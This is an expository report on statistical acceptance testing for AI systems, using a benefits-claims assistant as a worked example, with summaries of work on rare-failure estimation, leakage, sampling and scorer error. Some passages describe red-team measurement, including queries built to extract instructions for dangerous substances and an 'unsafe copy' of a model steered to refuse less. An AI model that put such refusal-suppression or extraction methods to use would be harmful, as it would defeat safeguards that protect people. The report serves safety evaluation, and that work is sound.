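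The danger is that the distribution has a different shape outside the range of the observed scores. Suppose one alteration in 100,000, such as a scratch in a particular place, makes the score jump past the danger level. A test with 1,000 altered copies has a 99% chance of missing it. The other scores look normal and the calculation gives 10⁻⁹, but the true rate is 10,000 times higher. Software is prone to this kind of failure. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part may fail because an identifiable stress became too great. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

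RoMA checks for normality with a standard statistical test, but the test can only examine the scores it is given. At first, only 1,282 of 10,000 images passed. For the rest, Levy and Katz applied a Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make them look more normal, and tested again. RoMA then produced a result for 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another, and returned "Fail" for the remainder. Returning "Fail" is right for a single image, but an average over the images that received a result may be too favourable if the network performs badly on the images that RoMA could not handle.

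Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA's estimates with exact failure rates for six small networks:

| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

RoMA's largest error is one percentage point, which is good accuracy for these networks but ten million times a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Failures were also common enough to estimate by simple counting. For five networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, RoMA estimated failure rates of 0.8% to 2.8%, but the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so the estimates could not be checked against it.

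The language models in the same paper were two versions of BERT, a network with 110 million parameters, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. When Levy and colleagues replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they added typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after the transformation, but RoMA's estimates of 5.56% and 6.06% were close to the exact rates of 5.39% and 6.16%. These results support using RoMA for failure rates around 5%, where the estimate depends mostly on the middle of the distribution, but they give no evidence about the far tail.

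A model that writes free text poses a more basic problem, because it has no fixed list of labels and therefore no "highest wrong score". RoMA could perhaps be adapted to the benefits assistant's choice between granting, asking and referring, but there is no obvious equivalent for the letter that explains the choice.

### The braking example

RoMA estimates a failure rate around one input. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended it to a whole category by averaging the results for 100 images and using Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. Average robustness scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, or failure rates of 0.48% to 0.09%. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.7%, so its error rate on them was far higher than these failure rates.

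The margin of error was 5 percentage points, and the reported chance of exceeding it was at most 0.16%. That figure relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires limits that the values can never cross. Levy and colleagues took the unusual step of setting these limits at five standard deviations either side, estimated from the data. With the natural limits of 0 and 1, the inequality would only guarantee that the chance of overestimating robustness by more than 5 points is at most 61%.

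Levy and Perl would test their emergency braking system on images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, using both tools to estimate how often simulated interference makes it miss the pedestrian. The system would pass only if the upper bound on the average failure rate was at most 10⁻⁹.

Aviation's limit is per hour, and a system that reads 30 images a second reads 108,000 in an hour. If every misread image counted as a system failure, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow one failure in about 9,300 hours of driving. Meeting the hourly limit would require a rate of about 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image. Butler and Finelli did a similar conversion for a flight system with ten inputs a second and got 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

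A single misread image is usually harmless because the next one arrives a thirtieth of a second later. But glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide them in the next, so the chance of missing ten images in a row may be far higher than if errors were independent. Converting an error rate per image into a failure rate per hour therefore requires a model of how long errors last and how often pedestrians step into the road.

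Failures would be better measured per emergency than per hour. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring the probability of failure on demand for safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. If a car has to brake in an emergency once in 1,000 hours (an invented figure), a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour allows one missed emergency in a million. Showing this at 99% confidence would take about 4.6 million emergencies with no failures. That might be possible in a simulator, if the emergencies were realistic and varied enough. Unnecessary braking would need a separate limit per hour.

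The proposed calculation would have another problem even if all the scores were perfectly normal. RoMA's normal curve reduces the number of altered copies needed for each image, but not the number of images. If the estimated failure rate were exactly zero for every image, a Hoeffding bound with limits of 0 and 1 would still not fall to 10⁻⁹ until the tester had used 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which the car's camera would take about 2.4 billion years to record. Levy and Perl recommend Hoeffding's inequality for choosing the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate the sample size their own limit would require. They do warn that the bound is so cautious that developers could abandon systems that are safe enough.

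### Forecasting the worst query

A tester can score a query to a language model by how likely it is to produce a bad answer. Of two queries that the model refuses in a single trial, one might produce a bad answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

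The method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the highest flood in a century. It fits a line to the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extends it. In an invented example, the worst query in a hundred has a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of producing the failure, and the worst in a thousand has a probability of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes it will keep halving with each tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then produce the failure about once in a hundred attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in ten. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to predict a serious failure that never occurred during the test.

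Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of rare failures on queries written to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted a curve to the ten worst queries in samples of 100 to 1,000, then used it to forecast the probability that the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would extract the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries in the sample.

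Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A developer can use such a forecast to decide where to look for problems, but an acceptance criterion needs an upper bound. A criterion with a consumer's risk of 5% can't be based on a forecast that is too low a third of the time. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to later work. The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so they don't cover users who adapt their queries to the model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the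 test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but could not check this.

### Sampling from an unsafe copy

Measuring each query's probability by running it thousands of times is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first did it the expensive way, with 313 harmful queries and 10,000 answers to each:

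| Model | Queries with a harmful answer when asked once | Queries with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then obtained similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer answers by using importance sampling. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity that makes refusals less likely. This version produces harmful answers often enough to study. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

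estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(x) · p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of answers, h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if it is not, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's probability of writing it. If the unsafe version writes a particular harmful answer once in ten attempts and the original writes it once in 10,000, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 answers, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

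The formula is correct on average for any unsafe version that can write everything the original can, but a single estimate can still be far off. If the original's harmful answers are of a kind that the unsafe version seldom writes, the sample will probably contain none of them and the estimate will be too low. When one does appear, it has a very large weight. Levy and Katz rejected importance sampling for their work partly because a few such samples can distort the result. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't detect this problem when failures are very rare. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, its 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

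The method also estimates the rate for one query at a time, and rates can vary enormously between queries with nearly the same meaning. For Phi-4, a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender had an estimated failure probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². A rewording that asked for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender" had a probability of 0.15%, 300 million times higher. Testers therefore learn little about other wordings from a precise estimate for one.

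Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 7,725 rewritten queries and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewrites of the same original question in both groups. Real users would ask questions the test had never included in any form.

Importance sampling also requires access to the model's weights, which a company that builds on someone else's model often lacks. The AI Act now requires the company and the model's developer to have a written agreement on technical access. This agreement could provide for the developer to run such tests on the company's queries.

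### Combining tests with other evidence

Aviation does not establish its own limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing software. Littlewood and Strigini describe the limit as excluding software faults, and the industry's software standard, DO-178, relies mainly on a strict and traceable development process. Levy and Perl cite DO-178's safety record as proof that quantitative limits can work for complex systems. The record is good evidence for the process, but it does not show that anyone verified 10⁻⁹ before the aircraft flew. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was still little hard evidence of how much recommended practices reduce failures.

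Lee and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, with every claim linked to its evidence and the reasoning that connects them. It can explicitly combine test results with formal proofs, expert judgement, studies of the model's internal workings and data from earlier use. A developer can also argue that a model cannot cause a certain harm, in which case how often it attempts that harm would matter less.

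Suppose the benefits office wants to prevent absurdly large payments. Tests show that the assistant recommends one on at most 0.1% of claims, and that an ordinary program that checks amounts misses at most 0.1% of those it should block. Multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of at most one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. An unusual currency format could easily confuse both. Butler and Finelli found a similar problem in systems that compare the outputs of several separately written programs. They concluded that experiments can't establish that the programs fail independently at such low rates, because this would take as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate. To support a rate of one in a million at 95% confidence without assuming independence, the office would need to test about three million claims without a joint failure.

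The office could make a stronger argument if the checking program were simple enough to be free of faults. Suppose experts have inspected it, perhaps with the help of a formal proof, and are 99% sure that it is perfect. A perfect program blocks every absurd payment, whatever the assistant does, so the probability of a joint failure is at most 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. This calculation doesn't require the two to fail independently, because whether the program is perfect doesn't vary from claim to claim. Littlewood and Strigini recommend distinguishing confidence that a program is perfect from a failure rate, and mention systems with two dissimilar parts as an application. The argument depends heavily on the 99%, which is a judgement about the program and its inspectors. It would hardly work for the language model itself, since nobody could plausibly claim that the model never makes a mistake.

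When the combined evidence still cannot show that the failure rate is within the limit, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options, which are not to deploy the system or to accept a less strict requirement, at least at first. The office could start with 1,000 claims a month and have caseworkers check every payment before it goes out. It would then be making a policy decision to accept a known amount of doubt, instead of certifying a failure rate it could not measure.

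## Choosing the situations to sample

The benefits office could test 5,990 claims without a failure and still learn little about its assistant if it picked the wrong claims. A confidence bound applies only to the population from which testers drew the cases. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its maker has promised a German customer 90% accuracy overall. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% and passes the program. Another tester, who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86% and fails it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a random sample of German cats and dogs would give 90.7%. Testing more images in the same proportions would not correct either tester's figure.

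### A description that outsiders can follow

Nessler and colleagues make a similar point with a knife for cutting vegetables. Its maker developed it using some apples, green broccoli and ripe watermelons, but it squashes crooked cucumbers. Testers learn little by asking whether the knife cuts vegetables, but they can find out how often it fails while someone prepares a meal in a private kitchen in Europe. The failure rate would probably be different in a restaurant kitchen, or in a private kitchen in China.

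To make such questions precise, they propose that every certified system have a "technical distribution", a written procedure for gathering one random case at a time in a way that covers the whole domain. They use a procedure because nobody can list all possible cases with their probabilities. The procedure has to include anything that affects the cases, such as a camera's resolution or the region where the system will work. It is clear enough if people who know the field, but did not help develop the system, all understand it the same way.

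The office could write "draw one claim at random from the register of all claims that arrived online or by post between 1 March and 31 August, and give the assistant every document attached to it on the day it arrived." An outsider with access to the register could follow this procedure and see what it leaves out, such as claims for winter heating costs. "A representative selection of typical claims" would not be clear enough, because two caseworkers would choose different claims.

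*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, uses this idea in its audit catalogue for AI systems. Nessler and colleagues also co-wrote this paper, so it isn't an independent check of their proposal. The catalogue requires a description of how cases arise in practice, the technical requirements for the input, and the sampling strategy. The example is a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If testers draw parts at random, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. If they draw equal numbers of each colour, 80% means that it is right about at least 60% of the red parts, so a buyer needs to know the sampling strategy to interpret the figure.

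People will still interpret the same description slightly differently. To deal with this, Schweighofer and colleagues borrow the legal idea of an "average informed user", whose understanding combines those of many reasonable readers. This user is hypothetical, but an assessor could ask two outsiders to draw samples separately, then check whether the samples contain a similar mix of cases.

Wiesbrock prefers to write the probabilities down. The modeller lists the features of the environment, such as season, weather and type of signal for a driverless train, and states how often each value occurs. The modeller also writes dependencies, such as snow being more likely in winter, as functions, and an algorithm calculates the probability of every combination. Each assumption is then open to challenge, but testers still have to find or create a case for each combination. A feature that nobody listed,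 such as whether the claimant's documents are upside down, may be over- or under-represented without anyone noticing.

### Fixed test sets and leakage

Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw fresh random cases after training has ended. They call it a fallacy to think that an authority could instead publish one set of claims for every provider to use. Fixed public test sets are useful for comparing methods in research, but once a certificate depends on such a set, nobody can rule out that information about it has reached the training process. This can happen without anyone training on the answers. If engineers know that the set contains many foreign pensions, they will work on foreign pensions, and the score will improve more than performance on other claims.

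Leakage also happens by accident. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a model for detecting pneumonia that researchers developed using 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers first split the images at random into training and test sets, so X-rays of the same patient ended up in both, and the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. When they later kept each patient's images in the same set, the model performed worse.

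TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found similar problems in commercial systems, including frames from one video in both the training and test data. Some developers tested only on data from German-speaking countries although they planned to sell their systems across Europe. Others imitated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions. The auditors also found test sets too small to support a conclusion and statistical tests based on wrong assumptions. The catalogue lists these as typical mistakes but gives no figures for how often each occurred.

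A provider that builds on someone else's language model usually can't check what the developer trained it on. Claims that arrived after the developer froze the model avoid this problem, because they can't have been in its training data. They are also the most recent, so they are a better guide to future claims.

An alternative is to keep the test set secret. In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary programme, AITE, that tests models on data their developers cannot see. Secrecy protects against leakage but doesn't make the cases representative. NIST warned against assuming that results on its first few datasets predict performance in all real uses, according to PYMNTS (*NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

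Secrecy also gives little protection against repeated attempts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites evidence that Meta tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and published only the best. Suppose a provider submits 27 versions of the benefits assistant, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit, to a test with a 5% consumer's risk. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 75%. The criterion should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the provider to disclose all of them.

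### Logged, written and synthetic cases

Logged use is usually the best source of test cases. Logs contain past claims in their real proportions, with claimants' own wording, spelling mistakes and bad scans. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that test conditions approximate real use as far as practical. The network, a group of nine countries and the EU, includes prompt format, interaction style and task complexity among those conditions. Logs supply all of these, but they come from the old service. They omit people who gave up halfway through the old form, and claimants may write differently once they know that a machine will read their claim. Claims also contain details of health and income, so the provider may have to run the test on the office's own computers.

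Experts can write cases that are missing from the logs, such as one in which a claimant has lost every document in a fire. Nobody knows how often these invented cases would occur, so a 4% failure rate on 500 of them does not estimate the failure rate in use. The office could set a separate condition for them, for example that the assistant must handle all of them correctly. It should leave them out of the count it compares with p₀.

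A language model can write thousands of synthetic claims overnight, but they may be tidier than real ones. If the same model powers the assistant, the assistant may also handle them unusually well because they are written in the model's own style. Nessler and colleagues accept synthetic cases as part of a test only if a precise mathematical argument supports their use in that application. For benefit claims, that argument would require comparing synthetic claims with real ones, and an office with enough real claims for a thorough comparison could test on those instead.

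A new service may have no logs to sample from. A supervised pilot, in which caseworkers check every recommendation before it takes effect, would provide real cases from the service. Until then, expert-written and synthetic cases can reveal faults, but any failure rate calculated from them depends on a guess about how often each kind of case will occur.

### Accuracy on these questions or on similar ones

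Even a well-drawn sample can support two different claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that set was sampled from.

If the office runs the same 100 claims a thousand times each, it will know the assistant's failure rate on those claims almost exactly, but it will still be unsure about other claims, because another 100 might have been harder. Generalised accuracy, which covers the whole population of claims, therefore has a wider confidence interval than benchmark accuracy, which covers only the 100 tested. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not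 in generalised accuracy. A certificate for future claims needs the generalised figure, and the test claims have to come from the same population as those future claims. Otherwise the figure describes only claims like those in the test.

Keller and colleagues separate the sources of variation with a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the equation is

ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = a + bᵢ

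where pᵢ is the language model's chance of answering question i correctly, a is its general level, and bᵢ is how much easier or harder question i is than usual. The method treats the values of bᵢ as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they spread. A wide spread means that performance varies a lot between questions. The remaining variation occurs within questions, when the language model answers the same one correctly on some runs and wrongly on others.

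NIST applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", a set of questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The averages don't show that the models were more consistent on each penguin question than on each fallacy question, but varied more in performance from one penguin question to another.

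The mixed model also gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it makes more assumptions. That trade-off is worthwhile when models fail often. An acceptance test for rare failures may contain only two or three failures, far too few to check whether the values of bᵢ follow a normal distribution. For the pass or fail decision, it is safer to run each claim once and use the exact bound. The mixed model is more useful for finding where failures concentrate.

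### What repeated runs are worth

Suppose a provider tests 100 prompts 30 times each and reports 3,000 outputs. How much these outputs are worth depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike two outputs are when they come from the same prompt. If the assistant always fails on the same prompts and never on others, ρ is 1. If every prompt has the same chance of failure on every run, ρ is 0. For k prompts with m runs each, the equivalent number of independent outputs is

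k × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5, or 15.5, and the 3,000 outputs carry the information of about 194 independent ones. Most of the benefit comes from the first few runs:

| Runs of each of 100 prompts | Total outputs | Equivalent independent outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 133 |
| 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 30 | 3,000 | 194 |
| No limit | No limit | 200 |

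Running 3,000 different prompts once each would be worth more than 15 times as much as running 100 prompts 30 times.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for some systems. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks, repeating each test ten times. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 percentage points. If ρ were 0, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points, so the observed figure implies a ρ of about 0.5. For a stronger agent, which solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, ρ is about 0.7. Both values are rough because ten runs give only an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation.

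The correlation matters most when a test finds no failures. A provider that treats 3,000 outputs as independent would report a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If those outputs are equivalent to only 194 independent ones, the bound is about 1.5%. A test without failures cannot be used to estimate ρ, so the provider would need a value from another source unless it counts prompts instead of outputs. If none of 100 randomly drawn prompts fails in any of its runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 3%, whatever the value of ρ.

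Clusters also form when a test includes several claims from one household, ten rewordings of one question or every response in one conversation. All the outputs may share one set of standing instructions, which makes the whole test a single cluster that is easy to overlook. In simulations by Messing, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because each extra item narrowed the interval without reducing the error from using a single prompt wording and a single scorer.

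If the certificate covers one office that has frozen its instructions, the instructions are part of the system and add no uncertainty. They do add uncertainty if the supplier wants the certificate to cover every office that writes its own, because a test at one office samples only one set of instructions, however many claims it contains.

### Limits for small groups

About 400 of the office's 20,000 monthly claims, or 2%, come from people who use an interpreter, so a random sample of 299 claims will contain about six of theirs. If none of the 299 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% overall but about 39% for this group. There is also a 15% chance that the sample contains three or fewer of the group's claims, and with three the group's bound rises to 63%.

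To get 299 claims from this group by random sampling, the office would have to test about 15,000. Stratified sampling requires far fewer tests. The testers divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a fixed number of cases at random from each. Here they could draw 299 claims from people who use an interpreter and 299 from everyone else. If neither set contains a failure, the assistant has met a 1% limit for each group. It has also met the overall limit, because an overall failure rate above 1% would mean that at least one group's rate was above 1%, and the assistant would pass that group's test at most 5% of the time.

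To estimate the overall failure rate from a stratified sample, testers have to weight each group's rate by its share of real use. Suppose claims with an interpreter make up 2% of real use, and the model fails on three of the 299 sampled but on none of the 299 other claims. The raw rate is 3 out of 598, or 0.5%, but the weighted estimate is 2% × 1%, or 0.02%. The raw rate is 25 times too high as an estimate of the overall rate, but testers who looked only at the weighted estimate would miss the 1% failure rate among claims with an interpreter, which may be a problem.

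The office needs more claims as the number of groups with separate limits grows. With ten groups and 299 claims each, it needs 2,990 claims. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.2% in every group has a 55% chance of passing each test but only a 0.25% chance of passing all ten. With the longer plan of 773 claims and three permitted failures per group, it passes all ten slightly less than half the time. Raising that chance to about 94% requires roughly 1,300 claims and seven permitted failures per group, or about 13,000 claims in all.

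Schweighofer and colleagues address the opposite error, a false pass in one of many tests, and recommend controlling the chance of at least one such error across the whole set. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. The correction is unnecessary when the assistant must pass every test, because extra tests then don't raise the consumer's risk, as with the severity classes. It is necessary if the certifier approves the assistant for whichever groups pass. If all ten groups have failure rates exactly at the limit, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Cutting the risk for each group from 5% to 0.5% keeps that chance below 5%, but raises the number of claims required per group under the zero-failure plan from 299 to 528.

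Combining characteristics also multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five languages and four age bands make 40 groups, which would need almost 12,000 claims at 299 each. A mixed model could estimate the error rates of small groups partly from data on large ones. This helps to find groups that may have high error rates, but it is weak evidence that a small group is safe, because the estimate partly assumes that the group resembles the others. The office will probably have to set separate limits only for the groups most likely to suffer from errors, and choose those groups before the test.

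### How much wording and chance matter

The style in which testers write the cases matters if small changes of wording affect a model's answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this effect on 13 language models, including GPT-4.1 and six versions of Qwen 3. They had a model reword questions about facts and mathematics, and discarded rewordings that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. They also switched off the models' random choice of words, so that differences in the answers would come from the wording of the questions.

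Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but individual answers were much less stable. For up to 23% of the questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the rewordings, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting results. Some rewordings may have changed the question, since human checkers agreed that only 92% to 98% of them kept exactly the same meaning. Stricter checks did not change the conclusions.

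A small change in accuracy can mean a large relative change in the failure rate. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 got 94.0% right in the original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. Its failure rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%, which could turn a pass into a fail.

Newer models seem somewhat less sensitive to wording. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, as agents that browse the web or handle customers' requests, using five rewordings of each task. Sensitivity varied a lot between models, but the latest ones generally showed modest improvements. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with reworded versions on four models and found no statistically reliable change in how often the models chose to deal with a particular subject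 first. However, this measure is an average, and averages changed little in the older models too. Individual choices may have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

A practical acceptance test samples real claims in claimants' own words. The sample then contains the variation in wording that the assistant will receive, in the right proportions, so testers don't have to measure its sensitivity to wording separately. Tidy cases written by experts don't have this advantage.

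Chance variation between identical runs is also considerable. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The variation persisted when they set the models to always choose the most probable word. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. By their calculation, summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a gain of two percentage points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

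Stronger models can be much steadier. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares two models, Luna and Sol, on finding the causes of faults in computer systems. Over three attempts at each case, agents succeeded in some and failed in others on 32% to 36% of cases with Luna, the weaker model, but on only 7% to 8% with Sol. However, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency remained low across all their models, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The kind of task evidently matters, so a provider should measure consistency on its own tasks.

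The instability is often confined to some of the tasks. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a test for coding agents, ran one agent five times on each of 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to deal with, because developers can find the tasks and fix them. That is true before release, but any such failures that remain afterwards are worse for claimants who reapply, because the system will probably fail on their claims again. In addition to the main test, a provider could rerun a few hundred claims five times each to see whether its system fails on the same ones every time.

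### Assistants without a settled population

The benefits office can describe its target population because claims arrive through known channels and for a known purpose. A general assistant has no such limits on its use. People use it for recipes, legal questions and computer code, and the mix changes as they discover new uses. Nessler and colleagues add that users who dislike an answer will rephrase the question or add to it until they get a better answer. Random sampling can't predict what these users will find, even when they have good intentions, let alone what someone trying to provoke a harmful answer will find.

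Conversations add a further difficulty because each user message after the first depends on the assistant's earlier replies. Testers can replay the opening messages from an old log, but the later ones respond to a different assistant. To sample whole conversations, testers need either a pilot with real people or simulated users, who may behave differently from real ones.

Nessler and colleagues suggest certifying a general assistant only for its responses to typical first prompts. Testers can sample this population, but it leaves out most of the responses from a chat service whose typical conversation contains 20.

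Narrowing the purpose is usually more helpful. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a chatbot that helps customers with faulty internet connections, where a request for a cake recipe is outside the permitted range of inputs. According to the guide, this range is often hard to specify. Narrowing the use makes it possible to describe the population, find enough cases and agree on what counts as a failure, but it does not make the model safer when people use it for something else.

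A narrow certificate therefore has to match the cases the system will accept. The benefits office could certify its assistant for housing claims in three languages and install a filter that sends all other claims to caseworkers. The filter will make mistakes, so testers should draw their cases from the claims it lets through, including those it should have stopped. If the filter sends 30% of claims to caseworkers, the certified failure rate applies only to the other 70%, and the office still has to pay caseworkers to handle the 30%.

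## Scoring outputs when the scorer makes mistakes

The sample sizes so far assume that the scorer labels every case correctly. ISO/DTR 24962 leaves scoring errors for later, but a provider with thousands of recommendations to score can't. Caseworkers are slow and expensive, so the provider will probably use a second language model as the scorer, and that model will pass some wrong recommendations and object to some right ones. Testers can correct for such mistakes if each case has a correct label, for example when the claimant's income is plainly above the ceiling. (Cases where competent people disagree about the label need different treatment.)

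### Two error rates

A scorer's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unacceptable outputs that it flags. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If the system's true failure rate is p, the scorer flags

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)p

of all outputs. For a system exactly at the limit, the flagged rate is FPR + (TPR − FPR)p₀.

If the limit is 1%, a scorer with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% flags 2.88% of outputs from a system whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit. More than two thirds of those flags are false alarms. A tester who compared the flagged rate directly with the 1% limit would reject even a flawless system, because the scorer would still flag 2% of its outputs.

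Providers often report how often a scorer agrees with people, but this figure is a poor guide to the error in the measured failure rate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a scorer with high agreement can still make the measured failure rate much too high or much too low. For example, a scorer that agrees with people on 98% of outputs could give a 2% failure rate for a system that never fails, or a 1% rate for a system that fails 3% of the time.

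The equation applies to human scorers too. If caseworkers wrongly reject one acceptable recommendation in a hundred, a flawless assistant appears to fail 1% of the time. A second caseworker should therefore review every rejection before it counts as a failure.

### The test by Feng and colleagues

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds an acceptance test on this equation. The test uses a small calibration sample with human labels and a much larger sample that only the model scores.

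1. People label the calibration sample, and the scorer labels the same outputs. Comparing the two sets of labels gives estimates of the TPR and FPR.
2. The tester calculates r₀, the flagged rate expected from a system exactly at the limit.
3. The tester lowers r₀ by a margin for chance variation, which gives the cut-off.
4. The scorer labels the large sample, and the system passes if the flagged share is below the cut-off.

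For a consumer's risk of 5%, the cut-off is

r₀ − 1.645 × √[ r₀(1 − r₀)/n + p₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ]

where n is the size of the large sample, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unacceptable and acceptable outputs in the calibration sample. The three terms under the root cover chance in the large sample, in the estimated TPR and in the estimated FPR.

The method works well with a lenient limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, the scorer again has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, and people have labelled 100 outputs, 25 of them as unacceptable. With 10,000 machine-scored outputs, r₀ is 24% and the cut-off is about 20.7%. A system with a true failure rate of 15% would pass roughly 98% of such tests, compared with about 76% if the tester used only the 100 human labels and the same kind of normal approximation.

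Feng and colleagues ran simulations with the same limit and sample sizes, then used three public datasets. For two of them, the systems under test were small language models that classified online comments (Jigsaw) as toxic or harmless and tweets (Hate Speech Offensive) as hateful or not. Larger models scored each classification as right or wrong. For the third, SafeRLHF, the scorers judged whether answers from an older chatbot, Alpaca-7B, were unsafe. In each experiment, they repeated the test 1,000 times on fresh samples.

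The risk of accepting a bad system stayed at about 5%. When the scorer had a high true positive rate (TPR) and a low false positive rate (FPR), the test also rejected fewer good systems than a test using human labels alone. In a simulation with a TPR of 95%, this advantage was large at an FPR of 5% and had disappeared by the time the FPR reached 50%.

For large samples, Feng and colleagues derive exactly when the scorer helps. The test beats human labels alone if

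(TPR − FPR)² > [ p₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − p₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

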